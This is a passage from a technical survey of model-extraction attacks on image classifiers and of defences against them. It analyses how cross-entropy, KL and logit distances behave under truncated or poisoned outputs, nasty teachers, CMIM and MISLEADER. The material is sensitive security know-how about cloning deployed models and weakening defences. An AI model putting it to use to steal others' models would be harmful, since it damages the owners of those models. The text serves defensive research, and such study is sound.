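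((K − k) / K) · (log of the mean missing probability − mean log of the missing probabilities)

If the service returns only the probabilities 0.962 and 0.020 from the four-class answer, the attacker assigns 0.009 to each of the other two classes. The logits computed for the two returned classes are both too low by 0.09, so their difference is still exact. The logit for class 3 is too low by 0.53 and that for class 4 is too high by 0.72, but the cross-entropy targets for classes 3 and 4 are off by only 0.005 each.

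The difference is larger with more classes. Suppose five of 1,000 classes have a total probability of 0.99, so the other 995 are each assigned about 0.00001. If the true probability of one of them is 0.00000001, its logit is too high by 6.9, but its cross-entropy target is wrong by only 0.00001. Over all 995 classes, the errors in the targets add up to at most 0.02, while the errors in the logits have no upper limit.

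Merging the missing classes avoids these errors for cross-entropy. A distance on logits can instead use only the returned classes, but it then leaves out the total probability of the rest.

### Labels against probabilities

Oliynyk and colleagues found that probabilities always gave the better clone, but their finding is based on six papers, and one set of later results is less uniform. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that let an owner recognize a stolen copy. They attacked ten victims, each with a different watermark, using either probabilities or labels only. On CIFAR-10, probabilities gave a more accurate clone for all ten victims in two attacks. The average gain was 6.4 points with Knockoff Nets and 10.1 points with JBDA, an older attack that starts from a few real training images and alters them.

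Hard labels did better in some of their other tests. With DFME on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, labels gave the better clone for eight of the ten victims. These clones were only 18% to 70% accurate with either output, so the attack was working badly and the labels' advantage may mean little. The runs with labels must also have used a different loss or different targets, since logits can't be recovered from a hard label.

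With Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-100, labels alone were better than soft labels for five of the ten victims. All five have watermarks built from ordinary training images or deliberately entangled with them. Such watermarks may distort the victim's small probabilities on normal inputs, which would make soft labels less useful.

The results of Sanyal and colleagues show how difficult it is to separate the effect of the output from that of the loss. On CIFAR-10, with computer-drawn shapes as proxy images, DFMS-HL trained the clone with cross-entropy on labels and reached 84.51% accuracy using 8 million queries. DFMS-SL used l_1 on recovered logits and reached 91.24% using 20 million queries. The 6.7-point gap therefore combines differences in the output, the loss and the number of queries.

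Going by the ablation of DFMS-SL, the loss function accounts for 2.8 points of the difference, so the richer output and the larger budget together account for the other 3.9. The budget may have contributed little, since Sanyal and colleagues found in a test with a smaller network that accuracy levelled off within 8 million queries.

Better proxy images narrow the gap between DFMS-HL and DFMS-SL. With photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, the two methods reached 92.06% and 93.96%, respectively. With only ten of those classes, they reached 85.53% and 90.88%. This makes sense if soft labels mainly help on images unlike the victim's training data, where the top class alone is a poor description.

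Other advantages, unrelated to the loss, can compensate for the missing probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues ran a data-free attack that used only labels and at most 45,000 queries, and reported results comparable to those of earlier data-free attacks that used at least a hundred times as many. Their queries came from a pretrained image generator, and some of their clones started from weights trained on ImageNet.

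### Prediction poisoning

Some defences change the victim's probabilities but leave its top class mostly intact, so that honest users still get the right answer. Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy and colleagues proposed after Knockoff Nets, alters each answer separately. As Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) describe it in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, the defender uses a randomly initialized network as a stand-in for the clone and computes the gradient that the unaltered probabilities would give it. The defender then looks for altered probabilities that turn this gradient as far as possible from its original direction.

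A gradient exists only for a particular loss, so the defender has to assume one. Ye and colleagues' summary does not name it, but cross-entropy is the likely choice, since Orekondy and colleagues used it for Knockoff Nets. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the clone's weights w is

Σ_j (C_j − V_j) ∇_w c_j

With cross-entropy, a change in the victim's probabilities has a proportional effect on the gradient. The same change affects the gradient of an l_1 loss on recovered logits only if it reverses the sign of the difference between a victim logit and the clone's corresponding logit. It then reverses that logit's entire contribution, however small the change in probability. An answer designed to mislead a clone trained with cross-entropy could therefore do either less or more harm to one trained with l_1.

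A limit on how far the defender may move the probabilities also affects the losses differently. The *MISLEADER* experiments limit the l_1 distance between the original and altered probabilities to 1.0. Changing (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) uses less than 2% of that limit. The change barely affects the cross-entropy target but lowers the third class's log-probability by 2.3.

*MISLEADER* tests prediction poisoning against DFMS-HL and DFME, which normally trains the clone with l_1. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 clone of a ResNet-34 victim, averaged over five runs.

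| Defence | DFME, CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-10 | DFME, CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| Random perturbation | 84.3% | 84.0% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.1% | 84.1% | 38.7% | 71.8% |
| *MISLEADER* | 40.7% | 71.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

Prediction poisoning lowered DFME's accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, but DFMS-HL's by less than one, as one would expect from a defence that mostly preserves the top class. On CIFAR-100, random perturbation alone lowered DFME's accuracy by 17 points, so choosing the perturbation to target a gradient added only three. The logits DFME recovers may simply be sensitive to any noise in small probabilities.

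The damage could also come through the generator, because perturbing the answers can easily hide the small differences from which DFME estimates its gradient. DFMS-HL's generator doesn't have this problem. DFME also has a larger query budget than DFMS-HL (20 million against 8 million on CIFAR-10, and 200 million against 10 million on CIFAR-100), so the table cannot show which loss is more robust.

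### Nasty teachers

A nasty teacher is a victim whose owner trains it from the start to give misleading probabilities. According to Ye and colleagues, Ma and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 with the objective

cross-entropy with the true label − ε · KL(Ṽ ‖ V)

where Ṽ is the output of a normally trained model and V that of the nasty teacher. The first term keeps the teacher accurate, and the second rewards it for moving its probabilities away from normal ones. No simulated clone appears in the formula. Its KL term matches the usual distillation loss, so the design fits a clone trained with KL better than one trained with an l_p distance.

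Suppose a normal model outputs (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for "dog", "wolf" and "truck", and a nasty teacher outputs (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). The top class is the same, and the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.18. The cross-entropy targets for the two unlikely classes each move by 0.08, while their logits each move by 2.2. Squared l_2 on logits gives these two classes far more weight than KL at T = 1 does, so a clone trained with it should match the altered outputs more closely but could be less accurate.

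Ye and colleagues tested nasty teachers on CIFAR-100 with seven distillation methods. They compared each student with a baseline student trained without a teacher, on true labels with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all classes equally. Ye and colleagues call a victim distillable if any method produces a student that beats the baseline.

Students trained on nasty teachers with ordinary KL scored between 0.5 points below the baseline and 0.1 above it. For each of the four pairs of teacher and student architectures, at least one of the seven methods beat the baseline, so Ye and colleagues count the nasty teachers as distillable. None of the seven is an l_p distance on logits.

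### Low conditional mutual information

Ye and colleagues' own defence, CMIM, makes the victim give nearly the same soft label to every image of a class. A clone then learns little from the soft label beyond the class itself. If V̄_y is the victim's average answer over images of class y, the conditional mutual information is the average over all images of

KL(V(x) ‖ V̄_y)

Suppose the victim outputs (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for one photograph of a dog and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) for another. The average is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each output has a KL divergence of 0.037 from it. If both outputs were (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the divergence would be zero, and the soft labels would give the clone no information about how the photographs differ.

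Changing the temperature can make small differences between the returned probabilities more visible. CMIM therefore adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy with the true labels. For each class, it penalizes the largest value of the measure over a range of temperatures. CMIM assumes no particular clone loss and is intended to remove the information that any extraction method would depend on. If all answers for a class were identical, the choice between cross-entropy and an l_p distance would matter little.

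In practice the answers are only close, and CMIM measures closeness by KL divergence. As shown earlier, a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small distance between logits, so the results for students trained with KL may not carry over to a clone trained on recovered logits. Ye and colleagues tested CMIM against ordinary KL, a reweighted KL, a method based on correlations between predictions, and four attack methods, including Knockoff Nets.

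All of these students did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but the best student for each pair of architectures was less than 0.3 points behind. Ye and colleagues also gave the baseline an advantage by trying 13 strengths of label smoothing and choosing one that made it more accurate than every distilled student. Because the margins are so small, this choice weakens the evidence for calling the teachers "undistillable".

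The term also doesn't mean that the victim is hard to copy. The best ResNet-18 student of a CMIM-trained ResNet-50 reached 78.64% on CIFAR-100, compared with the victim's 78.72%. Both this student and the baseline student had access to true labels. An attacker without labels would still learn a lot from the victim's top class, which CMIM leaves accurate.

### MISLEADER's assumed loss

*MISLEADER* replaces the victim with an average of three models of different architectures. For each model, the defender trains a simulated clone on altered training images with KL divergence as the loss, then adjusts the model to raise the clone's KL divergence while keeping the model accurate on normal images. If the DFME code ran unchanged, the experiments test this defence against a clone trained with a different loss. DFME's accuracy still fell sharply, which suggests that the defence does not depend on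 the clone using KL.

The accompanying theory is more restrictive. It assumes that the loss never exceeds a constant B, and bounds the gap between the defender's objective on n training images and its true average by an expression that includes

B · √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. *MISLEADER* calls the assumption mild and says that it holds for cross-entropy and KL when model outputs are bounded. Probabilities between 0 and 1 are not enough for this, because the KL divergence grows without limit as the clone's probability for a likely class approaches zero. If the clone gives every class at least τ, then B can be log(1/τ), or 13.8 for τ = 0.000001. The l_1 distance on probabilities never exceeds 2. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the term above is 0.076 with KL and 0.011 with l_1.

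A distance on logits is bounded only if the logits are bounded. The theory also covers only an attacker who minimizes the same loss that the defender uses, so it gives no guarantee against a clone trained with a different loss.

Other defences change the label itself. In *MisGUIDE*, Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) use a separate network to detect queries unlike the victim's training data, and answer some of them wrongly. They note that defences which only perturb probabilities do not apply when the service returns labels. Wrong labels affect cross-entropy too, and the earlier analysis of falsified labels applies if the errors are random.

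### Changing the loss under the same defence

None of these defence papers compares cross-entropy or KL with an l_p distance on the same clone and against the same defence. The closest evidence is from Ye and colleagues' tests, which include ordinary KL and decoupled KL. Ordinary KL weights the comparison among the incorrect classes by 1 − a, where a is the victim's probability for the correct class. Decoupled KL replaces this weight with a constant, so the unlikely classes count fully even when the victim is confident. In this respect it resembles a distance on logits. The table shows student accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two pairs of architectures. The sparse-output defence resembles top-k truncation.

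| Defence | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, KL | Same pair, decoupled KL | VGG-16 to ShuffleNetV2, KL | Same pair, decoupled KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction poisoning | 77.76% | 43.73% | 72.50% | 7.64% |
| Nasty teacher | 78.41% | 79.26% | 72.44% | 6.24% |
| Sparse outputs | 78.96% | 78.35% | 72.64% | 70.53% |
| CMIM | 78.21% | 78.13% | 72.53% | 72.46% |
| (Baseline without a teacher) | 78.76% | 78.76% | 72.65% | 72.65% |

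Under prediction poisoning, decoupled KL did far worse than ordinary KL with both pairs. This fits the idea that a loss that emphasizes unlikely classes is affected more when a defender falsifies their probabilities. But with the nasty teacher, decoupled KL was slightly better with one pair and collapsed with the other. The collapses may partly be training failures, because decoupled KL used weights of 4 or 8 on the unlikely classes, which produces larger gradients.

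Other columns in these tests differ in more than the loss. Under APGP, a defence that uses a small network to alter the probabilities, a ResNet-18 student reached 78.04% with ordinary KL and 2.57% with Knockoff Nets. Cross-entropy and KL train the clone identically at equal temperature, so the 75-point gap must come mainly from other parts of the two methods. The comparison also lacks an undefended teacher, so it can't show how much each defence lowered the students' accuracy.

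The missing experiment would use one victim and one fixed set of surrogate images, so that no generator influences the queries. The experimenter would store the victim's original answers along with versions that are rounded, truncated to the top few classes, or altered by each defence. Identical clones would train on each version with cross-entropy, KL at several temperatures, l_1 on probabilities, and l_1 and squared l_2 on recovered logits. Each loss would need its own step size and several runs. Comparing these clones with one trained only on labels would show whether the changed probabilities still contain anything useful.

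The experimenter should compare the clone's full probabilities with both the original and the altered outputs. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because a clone can become less accurate by faithfully copying altered probabilities. If a defence assumes the clone is trained with a particular loss, redesigning the defence for each loss in turn would also help. Otherwise a loss might look robust only because the defender had prepared for a different one.
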